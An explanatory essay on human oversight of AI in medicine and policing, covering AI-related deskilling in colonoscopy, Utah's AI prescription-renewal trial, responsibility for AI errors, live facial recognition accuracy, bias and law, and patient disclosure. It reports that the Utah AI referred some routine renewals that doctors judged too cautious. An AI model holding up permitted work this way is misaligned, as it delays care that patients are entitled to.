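A reviewer can catch an AI's errors only if she could do the task reasonably well herself, and relying on AI may gradually make her worse at it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. The 19 highly experienced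 doctors then used AI for some examinations but not others, so the researchers could compare their unaided work before and after the change.

| | Colonoscopies | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. But the study was observational and did not randomize which doctors were exposed to AI, so some other change at the same time could have contributed.

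The figures in the table give some reason to think so. The centres carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, 74% more than the 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Detection with AI in the second period was also lower than unaided detection in the first. Randomised trials have generally found that AI helps doctors find more adenomas, which suggests that the later patients had fewer of them or that the doctors were working under worse conditions. The study still found a fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but it couldn't adjust for everything.

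Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may have got used to waiting for the software to highlight a growth, and so looked less carefully when it was off. That would harm patients just as much, but doctors could probably recover their old habits quickly. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then tested them all unaided, would give a much clearer answer.

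AI may benefit patients examined today, but if the effect is real, later patients will depend on doctors who are less able to notice when the AI is wrong or to manage when it breaks down. Younger doctors might never acquire those skills. To keep up their skills, a screening service could have its radiologists work without AI one day in five. On the Swedish trial's figures, the service would find about 280 fewer cancers per million women screened, though some of those cancers would have been harmless. Women screened on those days would give up some chance of having a cancer found for other people's benefit, and few would have agreed to it.

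Medicine already accepts something similar when trainees practise on patients. It would be fairer for radiologists to practise on old scans with known outcomes, which takes staff time but gives no patient worse care. Some skills may also no longer be worth keeping. Few people worry that accountants have become worse at long division, but accountants can trust a calculator far more than a doctor can trust a tool that performs differently on another hospital's patients.

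### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which an AI system from the company Doctronic handles prescription renewal requests. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls it the first state-approved programme of its kind in the United States. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal law don't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled it did not plan to intervene.

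The system can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control, for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. It may not start a new prescription, change a treatment or handle controlled substances, and Doctronic also excluded all injectable drugs.

The trial has three phases, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. A clinician must authorise every request in the first phase, and Doctronic will check 10% of cases in the second and random cases in the third. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the trial was still in its first phase seven months after the launch. Utah designed the programme for an AI that acts alone, but the AI had so far only advised.

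The state published results for the first five months in May. The percentages that Fierce Healthcare reports work out as follows.

| | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **720** |
| First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Only a second doctor agreed | 43 |
| Neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| **AI referred the request to a doctor** | **280** |
| Doctor thought this was right | 193 |
| Doctor thought this was too cautious | 87 |

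For every 1,000 requests, the AI acting alone would have renewed about 22 prescriptions that neither doctor would have approved on the information available. Most of these renewals might have been harmless. The state's page, written about three months into the trial, reports no serious safety incidents and says the disagreements reported so far carried at most a "minor-to-moderate risk".

These results may make the AI look better than it is. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each case on information the AI had collected, so they could easily miss anything it had failed to ask about. A second doctor looked at a renewal only when the first had not approved it, so second opinions could raise the rate of agreement with the AI but not lower it. The sample was also small. The state has started an independent review.

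The second doctor would have approved about two-thirds of the renewals that the first doctor held up. If the second doctors were right, the first ones were stopping two sound renewals for every doubtful one. That may be reasonable for the sake of safety, since a request for more information usually only delays the renewal.

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, describes a plan for doctors to review the AI's output for the first 250 patients. Later phases will depend much more on what this first phase shows. If the doctors checked 250 renewals and found no dangerous ones, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, because at that rate a set of 250 would contain no dangerous renewals about 5% of the time. Checking 10% of cases is also weak protection against rare errors. If 10 of 10,000 renewals were dangerous, there would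 be a 35% chance that the sample contained none of them.

Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the trial's immediate suspension in April and complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The board considers a renewal a medical decision because a doctor may need to adjust the dose or check for side effects and new drug interactions. The state replied that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation, and has since set up a joint working group with the board. The state also considered whether to require Doctronic to obtain patients' existing health records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs the advantages of such access against the information clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription. This is a fair comparison because doctors also renew prescriptions with incomplete records.

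The benefits are still uncertain. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that 125,000 Americans die avoidably each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed, and that difficulty getting prescriptions accounts for about 30% of the problem. Those are the company's figures, and after three months the state said it had no robust evidence of benefit. The experiment is growing anyway. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) describes pilots with three more companies and reports that the large health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on.

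TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes Michelle Mello of Stanford, who warns of "scope creep", in which a developer makes big changes to an accepted tool without as much scrutiny as the original received. Doctronic already hopes to add more drugs, including weight-loss and diabetes injections, once it has shown that the system is safe. It also says it can adjust the system to approve more renewals where doctors found it too cautious. Either change would make the first phase's results a less reliable guide to later safety.

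### Who should answer for an error

When an AI acts alone and harms someone, it may be hard to find a person to hold responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) called this a *responsibility gap*. He argued that we blame people for what they could control or foresee, and that nobody can fully predict what a learning machine will do. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that a human reviewer, who appears to close this gap, may become a "moral crumple zone". In her analogy, the reviewer absorbs the blame and protects the system and its makers, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

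There is a case for blaming reviewers, because they are professionals with a duty to the people affected and the prospect of blame may make them more careful. Blame seems fair in some cases. The officers who arrested Choudhury had both pictures, and nothing suggests they lacked the time to check where he had been. But blaming reviewers doesn't give a nurse more than two minutes per alert or a doctor access to a health record she can't see. It may even lead reviewers to follow the AI to protect themselves, if they expect more trouble for wrongly overruling it than for wrongly agreeing with it.

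A reviewer can reasonably be held responsible for missing an error if a competent reviewer with the same time and information would probably have caught it. An operator can measure this by slipping known errors into reviewers' normal work, as the mammography researchers did, provided that it stops those errors before they reach a patient. If reviewers catch most of them, one who misses an obvious error bears some responsibility. If they catch one in five, the operator knows that its safeguard doesn't work and bears most of the responsibility for later errors.

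Operators therefore owe reviewers enough time, independent information and real authority to disagree, and need to keep records showing whether the checks happened. Developers owe operators an honest account of where their systems fail. They should also bear some of the cost when a system fails in a way no reviewer could have noticed. Philosophers who doubt that responsibility gaps exist can point to these duties, because even if nobody could foresee a particular error, someone decided how many reviewers to employ and whether to test them.

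Utah agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract with the state, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. Mello finds it unclear how far the company would be accountable if prescribing errors injured patients. One solution is to make the company pay for any injury its AI causes, even if no one was at fault. Patients would not have to prove what went wrong inside the software, and the company would have a strong reason to find errors early. But doctors don't face such a rule, so it could discourage the use of an AI that made fewer errors than they do. Eric Bressman, of the University of Pennsylvania, proposes licensing clinical AI much as states license doctors. This would set a standard before anyone is hurt, but it would not by itself compensate injured patients.

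Paying compensation doesn't guarantee that an operator learns from an error either. Thames Valley Police admitted to Choudhury that bias in the software might have led to his arrest. An officer then told him there was no need to raise the case for wider learning within the force, because senior people were already reviewing face recognition.

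## Whom to watch and for what purpose

Between April and July 2026, police in Essex, a county east of London, scanned 353,000 faces in the street and arrested 57 people. Their facial recognition system gave 173 alerts, and officers approached someone after 143 of them. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports these figures from an announcement by the software's supplier. Almost everyone scanned was just walking past. Whether the arrests justify scanning them depends on whom the police were looking for and whether they could have found those people another way.

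### How live facial recognition works

*Live facial recognition* compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist, unlike a search of the Police National Database, which starts with a stored picture. The steps below follow Essex Police's published procedure (2026).

| Step | What happens | What the force chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Watchlist | Staff load pictures of the people they want to find | Who qualifies, and which pictures are good enough |
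| Camera zone | Cameras film everyone who walks through one stretch of street | The place, the date and the length of the operation |
| Comparison | Software converts each face into a set of numbers and scores its similarity to the watchlist pictures | Which software to use and how to test it |
| Threshold | The software raises an alert if the best score is high enough | The score needed |
| Alert | A trained member of staff compares the two pictures | How many staff to provide and how to train them |
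| Officer's decision | An officer decides whether to approach the person, then checks who they are | What an officer needs before making an arrest |
| Deletion | The system deletes the data on unmatched faces at once, and staff delete the watchlist within 24 hours | How long to keep ordinary video |

A superintendent normally authorises each operation, for up to seven days at a time. The superintendent must be satisfied that less intrusive methods have failed or would probably fail, and have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone on the watchlist will pass the cameras. An alert alone should not ordinarily lead to an arrest. These are sensible rules, but the superintendent belongs to the force that wants to use the cameras, and no judge has to approve the operation. The force also keeps ordinary video of the area for up to 31 days, so deleting the face data doesn't remove every record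 that someone was there.

### Counting errors per face and per alert

In 2024–25, London's Metropolitan Police had 2,077 facial recognition alerts, of which 2,067 were correct, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The ten false alerts amount to about 1 in 330,000 faces scanned, or about 1 in 200 alerts. A commuter who wants to know her chance of a false alert needs the rate per face, while an officer about to stop someone needs the rate per alert.

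| | London, 2024–25 | Essex, April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | about 3.3 million | 353,000 |
| Alerts | 2,077 | 173 |
| False alerts reported | 10 | 0 |
| Arrests | 962 | 57 |
| Faces scanned per arrest | about 3,500 | about 6,200 |

(The number of faces in London is calculated from a rounded error rate. Someone who walks past twice counts as two faces.)

A false alert rate per face can make a poor system look good, because nearly all the faces belong to people who aren't on the watchlist. The College of Policing's national guidance, *Key performance metrics* (2022), suggests that false alerts should be no more than 1 in 1,000 faces in most situations. In Essex, that would have allowed 353 false alerts, alongside the 173 alerts that the force counted as correct. The force could therefore have met the standard even if two in every three alerts were wrong.

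Neither rate measures how many wanted people the cameras miss. To measure that, a force has to send people whose pictures are on a watchlist past the cameras. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that University of Cambridge researchers did this in Chelmsford with 188 actors, and that the Essex system recognised only 50.7% of them. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the same software at the same threshold recognised 89%. The laboratory used recorded video of volunteers who had been told not to look down at their phones and had been carefully photographed the same day. Wanted people get no such instructions, and the police may have only an old picture of them, so the Cambridge figure is probably closer to what happens in the street.

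### Why Essex reported no false alerts

The laboratory also found a false alert rate of about 1 in 5,700 with a watchlist of 18,000 pictures. At that rate, Essex should have had about 62 false alerts instead of none. Both used a threshold of 55, so the threshold doesn't explain the difference.

Watchlist size explains most of the difference in false alerts, because a watchlist a tenth as long should produce about a tenth as many. The 16 recent deployments listed on Essex Police's website had watchlists averaging about 2,230 pictures. Scaling the laboratory's rate to that length gives about one false alert per 46,000 faces, or eight false alerts.

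If the laboratory's rate were exact, Essex would have had only about one chance in 2,000 of seeing no false alerts. But that rate comes from just seven false alerts involving three volunteers, none of them white, and most people in Essex are white. The software also now rejects poor watchlist pictures. Such pictures had caused most of the force's earlier false alerts, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025), which record a discussion with an independent advisory group.

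The way police count alerts may also hide some errors. Under Essex Police's (2026) definitions, an alert is "true" if the two pictures show the same person and "confirmed true" only after an officer has spoken to that person. In 30 of the 173 cases no officer intervened, so the force relied on someone's comparison of the two pictures. The website also records one "incorrect intervention" in a deployment with no reported incorrect alerts, perhaps because officers approached the wrong person after a correct alert.

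The force's earlier false-alert rate depends heavily on how many faces it scanned. Its website lists four false alerts in 76 deployments and "more than 108,000 faces", or about 1 in 27,000. But Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026) quotes a Guardian report that Essex scanned 2.2 million faces in 2024 and 2025, which would make the rate about 1 in 550,000. The larger figure is more plausible, since 108,000 would mean only about 1,400 faces per deployment, compared with 16,000 in 2026. If it is correct, the force's website mistakenly overstates its system's false-alert rate by a factor of about 20.

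### Why Essex paused and resumed

Essex began regular deployments in August 2024 and stopped a year later, after the Cambridge researchers found that the system recognised Black people on the watchlist significantly more often than people from other ethnic groups. Biometric Update's July report attributes the pause to an audit by the data protection regulator. The force attributes it to the Cambridge findings, which fits the dates better, because the last deployment was in August 2025, before the audit in November.

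If a Black man and a white man are wanted for the same offence and both walk past the cameras, software that is unusually good at recognising Black people makes the Black man more likely to be arrested. That is a bias, even though an innocent Black passer-by loses nothing from it. The study also raised a concern about innocent people. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, report that four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, although only a quarter of the participants were. That would happen by chance about 4% of the time.

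The National Physical Laboratory's report reached the force three months after the Cambridge one. It too found the highest recognition rate among Black men (94%) and the lowest among white men (86%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Both studies found a gap in the same direction, and a result that isn't significant doesn't show that no gap exists, but Essex presents the studies as disagreeing.

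According to Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the police's chief scientific adviser advised against a threshold above 55, because officers would miss more offenders. He said the force could go down to 51, but that finding 1.7% more people was "not necessarily worth" a rise of 0.23% in false alarms. The 0.23% applies to far more people than the 1.7%. It also matches the laboratory's results for a watchlist of 180,000 pictures, so it needs scaling down for a smaller one. On Essex's figures for 2026, the lower threshold would find roughly three to six more people and produce about ten more false alerts. Two or three false alerts for each extra person found might be acceptable if the person were wanted for rape, but much less so if they were wanted for shoplifting.

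The force revised its procedures, the supplier adjusted the software, and deployments resumed in April 2026 with the threshold still at 55. Essex says its past results show no disparity between groups after an alert. But it doesn't normally record the ethnicity of people on its watchlists, so it can't tell whether the system still finds some groups more often than others.

Essex had been making about ten arrests a month with the cameras, so the seven-month pause may also have meant about 70 fewer arrests, although police probably found some of those people by other means. That seems a reasonable trade-off for checking a suspected racial bias, but running the tests before the first deployment would have been less disruptive.

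### The proportionality test

European human rights law protects private life, but lets the state interfere with it for purposes such as preventing crime. The interference must be "in accordance with the law", which means published rules must limit what officials can do, and it must be proportionate. British courts usually divide proportionality into four questions.

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right?
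2. Does the measure help to achieve the aim?
3. Could a less intrusive measure achieve about as much?
4. Do the benefits outweigh the harm to the people affected?

Finding people wanted for violent crimes easily passes the first question. On the second, the cameras lead to arrests, but it is less clear that they reduce crime. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, with 173 arrests in six months and reports that crime there fell by 10.5% from the year before. It gives no comparison with similar places without cameras, so the fall may have had other causes.

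The third question is harder to answer than police statements suggest. If a wanted man is living at his registered address, officers can look for him there without scanning anyone. Nobody has published how many of the 57 people arrested in Essex the police would not otherwise have found, which is the number that matters. The supplier says the police could not have made the same 143 interventions with their earlier methods, which may be true but doesn't show how many of those people the police would have found eventually.

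For the fourth question, the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy proposed a *weight formula*:

W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

Suppose police want to scan commuters at a station to find a violent man. The top line is for the commuters' privacy and the bottom line is for the safety of his possible victims. I is how badly scanning would damage privacy, or how badly not scanning would damage safety. A is how important each interest is in general, and R is how reliable the evidence of damage is. Alexy gives I and A values of 1, 2 or 4, for light, moderate and serious, and R a value of 1, ½ or ¼. Privacy takes priority if W is above 1, and safety does if W is below 1.

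We assume that privacy and safety are equally important in general, so A₁ and A₂ cancel out. An attack would be serious (4), but the evidence that the cameras would prevent one is weak (R₂ = ¼), so the denominator is 1. The scanning is certain to happen, so R₁ is 1. If being scanned is a light intrusion (1), W is 1 and the result is a tie. If it is a moderate one (2), W is 2 and the cameras should stay off. If the police then learn that the man uses this station every morning, R₂ rises to ½. W falls to ½ for a light intrusion, which favors using the cameras, and to 1 for a moderate one, which is a tie.

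Critics object that the numbers only restate a judgement someone has already made. They are largely right, because the formula can't determine whether being scanned is a light or a moderate intrusion, and in this example the result depends entirely on that choice. The formula may still help two people find out where they disagree. Better intelligence about the man's movements could settle an argument about R₂, but it wouldn't change the mind of a commuter who thinks the police have no business scanning her face.

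The formula also leaves open whether many small intrusions add up to a large one. In 2020, in a case Ed Bridges of Cardiff brought against South Wales Police, the Court of Appeal found that the effect on Bridges was negligible and did not become weightier simply because the cameras had scanned many other people too. Yet a hospital adds up the five minutes that nurses spend on each false sepsis alert, and a court could add up small intrusions in the same way. The best answer is that some harms are too slight to outweigh a grave one, however many people suffer them. Most people would not let someone die to spare a million others a mild headache. But that answer works only while each person is scanned occasionally. If cameras spread across a city, the same commuter might pass dozens a week, and the police could in principle reconstruct her movements.

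### Two court cases with different results

Bridges nevertheless won his case, mainly because South Wales Police had left individual officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to put the cameras. In April 2026 the High Court rejected a similar challenge to the Metropolitan Police.

One of the claimants was Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker whom officers stopped near London Bridge in February 2024. The software had matched him with his brother, who was on bail on suspicion of seriously injuring Thompson. The officers doubted they had the right man but still questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. The other claimant was Silkie Carlo, director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch.

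In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) explain that the claimants first challenged an older policy. The police replaced that policy in September 2024 and later agreed to pay Thompson a settlement, so the court ruled only on the newer, more specific version. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) sets out its rules. Police may use live facial recognition cameras in crime hotspots, to protect events or sites, or where they have intelligence about a particular person. In hotspots, the policy limits the watchlist to five categories of people. Police identify hotspots by dividing London into hexagons and ranking them using three years of crime data. The top quarter in each local command area qualify.

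The two courts applied the same legal test, and the cases differed because the police forces had different policies, not because the judges disagreed about the law or how much privacy matters. The 2026 judges never weighed privacy against safety, because the claimants did not argue that the cameras were disproportionate. A policy can be clear about where officers may scan people and still allow too much scanning, so the decision is much narrower than The Record's headline, *UK court determines police use of live facial recognition legal*, which reflects how people widely understood it.

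Under the hotspot rule, the top quarter of hexagons in every command area qualify, so even the safest part of London has hotspots. The claimants argued that, in practice, police could choose almost any busy place in the city. The court accepted that the rules and officers' professional knowledge of London were together enough to prevent arbitrary choices. Thompson plans to appeal, and Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight* asks the public to help pay for the appeal.

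### The case for and against watching a crowd

The best argument for face recognition cameras is that they help police find people who have seriously harmed others. The Metropolitan Police have made 2,100 arrests with them since 2024, including 100 sex offenders and suspects in rape and domestic abuse cases, according to police statements reported by The Record. Each arrest may prevent further crimes. Home Office research cited by POST also found that 64% of people supported police use of face recognition and 11% opposed it. But people who approve of a search for a rapist may not approve of the same cameras at a protest, so answers to one general question are weak evidence of support for particular uses.

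Big Brother Watch (2026) objects to scanning the general public because police usually need a reason to check someone's identity, and the cameras check everybody to find a few people. The police reply that the system deletes unmatched faces almost immediately, and that an officer looking at the crowd with a folder of photographs would be doing the same thing. That comparison is fair for one officer on one street, but no officer could compare 16,000 faces with 2,230 photographs in a day, and many people feel safe in a crowd because nobody can check that many faces.

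Face recognition may also keep people away from lawful protests. Carlo, a campaigner, says she has avoided some events because of the cameras. Her experience alone doesn't show how common this is, and it would be hard to measure because police figures don't count people who stay at home. In May 2026 the Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition at a protest for the first time, according to Statewatch.

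The choice of location can be unfair even if the software isn't. If police put most cameras in districts where many Black people live, they will scan and stop more Black people than they would elsewhere, whatever the error rates. Choosing locations by recorded crime may not solve this, because police record more of some crimes where they already patrol more. Garbett (2026), in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, argues that police use the cameras disproportionately against Black people. In the High Court, the claimants barely developed their discrimination argument, so the judges did not settle the matter.

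### How purposes spread

The same report states that the arrests are mainly for theft rather than violent crime. This matters for proportionality because the benefit is smaller while the intrusion on passers-by is the same. A force can justify buying cameras as a way to catch rapists, then add shoplifters to the watchlist at almost no extra cost.

Adding names to a watchlist can be reasonable. In April 2026 Essex Police extended its watchlists to missing people at medium risk of harm, who may be glad to be found. But the force's rules also allow pictures of victims, possible witnesses and close associates of wanted people. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival in London, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders, according to the Home Office, and arrested seven for breaking the conditions they were under. People will disagree about whether checking the other 79 was sensible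 supervision, or whether someone who has served a sentence and is obeying the rules should be able to go to a carnival without being stopped.

Data collected for one purpose can also be used for another. POST reports that British police have run face searches on the passport database, which holds pictures of more than 45 million people who supplied them in order to travel. Essex's procedure has a category for pictures that people gave to a business or another person without expecting the police to see them. A superintendent may add such a picture to a watchlist if the need is great enough.

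Reusing data can undermine the purpose for which an organisation first collected it. Suppose a hospital records patients' addresses so that it can send them appointment letters, and an immigration agency then asks for the list. The agency may find some of the people it is looking for. But other patients, including some with infectious diseases, may hear about the sharing and stay away, which would make the hospital less able to care for patients. A hospital that considers only the agency's gains would miss this harm, which may continue long after the sharing stops. Police could face a similar problem if victims of crime came to fear that reporting it might put their own faces on a watchlist.

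Writing down a narrow purpose at the start helps, as long as changing it requires a new decision. Police in Essex need fresh authority to use a deployment for a new purpose. This prevents unplanned changes on the day, but the force can still widen its general rules in small steps.

### What European and British law allow

The EU's AI Act restricts live face recognition by purpose. Police may use it against serious crimes such as terrorism (Gikay, 2025), to search for missing people and certain victims, and to prevent an imminent threat to life. A country must first pass a law allowing such use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each operation in advance. If most London arrests are for theft, these rules would prohibit much of what London's police now do with it.

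Britain has no law specific to face recognition. In November 2026 the government proposed one that would require police use to be proportionate and based on intelligence, with the technology "only used when officers believe wanted people could be present in an area". Wanted people could nearly always be present in a busy city centre, so this condition may rule out very little. Stricter proposals would require developers' systems to pass independent tests for bias and let a new watchdog ask a court to stop a police force that broke the rules.

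The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who currently oversees these cameras, welcomes the plans in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) but asks how the law will measure necessity and proportionality. Parliament could answer part of that question by listing the crimes that justify scanning a crowd, as the EU does. The list would stop police from using the cameras for some crimes that matter a great deal to their victims. Without one, each force will keep deciding for itself how serious a crime has to be.

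Shops need rules as well, and the government has promised a separate code for them. The EU's ban on live face recognition applies only to law enforcement, although data protection law still covers shops. A shop's watchlist may include people who have never been convicted and aren't police suspects. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that a former security guard knew of 10 to 15 cases in which staff had added someone maliciously. Facewatch, the company whose cameras his shop used, says its system has strict rules and safeguards against misuse. It sends retailers more than 500,000 alerts a year, and Big Brother Watch has heard from 21 people who say a shop wrongly listed or matched them. These figures can't be used to calculate an error rate, because most people wrongly turned away have probably never heard of Big Brother Watch.

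## What people are told and whether they can refuse

In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults, only 16% said a doctor or other healthcare provider had ever used AI in their care, and another 46% weren't sure (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*). *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026) compares these figures with an American Medical Association survey in which 81% of doctors said they used AI in their practices. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the 81% includes 9% who weren't sure which kinds of AI their practices used, and a doctor who uses AI for only a few patients still counts. But patients who don't know about an AI system can't ask about it or object to it.

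### Notice, consent and opting out

An operator can give people three different things, which protect them in different ways.

| | What the operator does | If the person does nothing | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tells people that it uses AI | The AI runs | The ability to ask questions, complain or go elsewhere |
| Right to opt out | Gives notice, and stops using the AI for anyone who objects | The AI runs | People who object strongly |
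| Consent | Asks each person first | The AI stays off | Each person's control over their own body and data |

Consent and a right to opt out differ mainly in the default, which matters because people who are ill or busy often do nothing.

*Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (2026), in the *Michigan Law Review*, proposes requiring doctors to tell patients when AI has played a meaningful part in a diagnosis or treatment decision, but would not let patients veto its use or insist on a human alternative. Many American courts require doctors to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know before accepting treatment. The article argues that this includes who, or what, made the diagnosis, since courts already treat it as relevant that a different surgeon operated or a trainee took part.

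The comparison with surgeons is imperfect, because a patient who hears about a substitute surgeon can postpone the operation. Being told about AI helps a patient less if she can't decline it, but she can still ask for a second opinion, and she will know to ask about the AI if something goes wrong.

Consent requires understanding as well as a signature. In the Pew survey, only 22% of people who said a provider had used AI in their care thought they understood very or extremely well how it was used.

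### The debate among hospital leaders

*Should hospitals tell patients when AI is involved in their care?* (Bruce, 2026) reports on a September debate between Mass General Brigham's chief health information officer, the head of the AI company K Health and a cardiologist at ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research. Slashdot's *Patients Aren't Being Told About the AI Systems Advising Their Care* summarises an earlier investigation, from 2020, by the news site STAT. It found that hospitals often used software to predict which patients would deteriorate, and did so without telling them.

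In the Pew survey, 72% of patients said it was very or extremely important that providers tell them about AI, and 63% wanted more say over its use, three times the share who were comfortable with the say they had. It is easier to ask for more information when you aren't told how many notices that would mean, and 56% wanted to know even about AI that schedules appointments. But patients did distinguish between uses, since a larger share, 81%, wanted to know about AI that analyses scans.

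Supporters of disclosure also argue that it protects trust, because a patient who discovers the AI by accident may wonder what else the hospital hasn't mentioned. UC San Diego Health uses AI to draft replies to patients' messages and adds a note that a named doctor has reviewed and edited the text. The Becker's Hospital Review article *Should health systems disclose when they’re using AI?* reports that some members of the health system's AI committee pointed out that doctors already use other shortcuts without saying so, and that the note might worry patients, but the committee decided to include it.

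Patients may care less about this in practice than surveys suggest. One man who used Mass General Brigham's AI-supported app told CBS News that the AI was "totally invisible to me". He was describing a visit that had gone well, in which a doctor who knew his medical history renewed his prescriptions.

Opponents of disclosure ask why hospitals should single out AI. *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025), by Michelle Mello and colleagues at Stanford, compares AI with older aids that doctors rarely discuss with patients, such as software that reads electrocardiograms. Patients also sign so many forms that they may not read another. Those who do may become anxious and refuse a tool that would have helped them. Doctors may also feel that disclosing a poor tool fulfills their duty, when they should stop using it.

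These are good reasons not to ask for consent to every piece of software, but weaker reasons for telling patients nothing. Some people go further and argue that patients implicitly consent to any standard practice. Bioethics Today's *AI, Informed Consent, and Fallacious Reasoning* rejects this because the practice became standard partly through hospitals using AI without telling anyone, and patients can't have agreed to something they didn't know about.

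A graded rule for notice and consent seems better than treating all AI alike. Researchers interviewed by the journalist Kusterbeck suggest considering how independently the AI acts, whether it changes the patient's care and how much risk it adds. Patients might not need to be told about a tool that only gives clinicians information, but they would need to consent to one that makes its own decisions. Under this rule, Doctronic's prescription system would need consent once it acted alone. A sepsis alarm would require telling patients at most, because a nurse checks each alert before it affects care.

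Some professional bodies are stricter about disclosure. The American College of Physicians tells doctors to disclose any AI involved in a patient's care, according to epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026). Alberta's medical regulator, CPSA, requires doctors to tell patients even about AI that takes notes, but to obtain consent only "where appropriate" (*When using AI, what does a physician or physician assistant need to*, 2026).

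### What disclosure does to trust

Telling patients that AI drafted a message may slightly lower their opinion of it. GIANT Health's *Should health care providers tell patients they are using AI?* describes an experiment, published by Cavalier and colleagues in 2025, in which Duke University researchers showed more than 1,400 patients replies drafted by AI or by people. Each reply had a label attributing it to AI or to a person, or no label. Patients rated the AI drafts about 0.3 points higher on a five-point satisfaction scale, but rated a message about 0.1 points lower if the label attributed it to AI. These patients had volunteered to advise the health system and were rating invented messages, so people waiting for real test results might react more strongly.

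The content of the notice may matter more than whether there is one. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which patients were more open to AI making decisions about their care than providers assumed, as long as people oversaw it. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (Nayan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar emphasis in 6,514 posts from Reddit's medical forums. About 32% of the posts concerned human oversight and 29% concerned safety, while fewer than 1% concerned sharing data with third parties. The posters included clinicians and students, so they don't represent patients in general.

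UC San Diego addresses this concern by naming the doctor who checked the message in its note. But if the doctor barely reads the drafts, the note falsely reassures patients, and they would be better off with no mention of a reviewer.

A fall in trust is sometimes justified. Patients who learned that an alarm missed most cases of sepsis would be right to trust it less, and a hospital that kept quiet to preserve their trust would be relying on their ignorance.

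### The laws in force

The United States has no broad federal law on telling patients about AI, according to Fox News' *How AI could transform Americas healthcare system*, but several states have passed their own. Under California's AB 3030, a provider that uses generative AI to write a message about a patient's health must say so and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed clinician has reviewed the message. UC San Diego's note therefore goes beyond what the law requires. Another California law, SB 1120, bars health insurers from letting AI alone decide that a treatment isn't medically necessary.

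Texas has a broader disclosure law, HB 149, in force since January 2026. It requires providers to clearly disclose AI that they use in a patient's care, according to Censinet's *The Informed Consent Frontier*. Read literally, this requirement covers a sepsis alarm, while California's law on messages does not. A company with hospitals in both states might have to tell patients in Dallas about software that it could use without disclosure in Los Angeles.

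Neither state's disclosure law gives patients a right to refuse the AI. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told Medical Economics (2025) that ordinary consent law mostly imposes no duty to disclose AI, with exceptions such as when a patient asks directly or the AI is material to a decision about surgery.

### A patient who refuses the sepsis alarm

A woman entering hospital might read a notice about the sepsis alarm and ask the staff to switch it off for her. The results from Tufts Medicine give a rough idea of what she would give up.

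| Per hospital stay | All patients | Under 34 | Over 69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct advance alert | 2.0% | 0.25% | 4.7% |
| Chance of a false alert | 12% | 0.8% | 30% |

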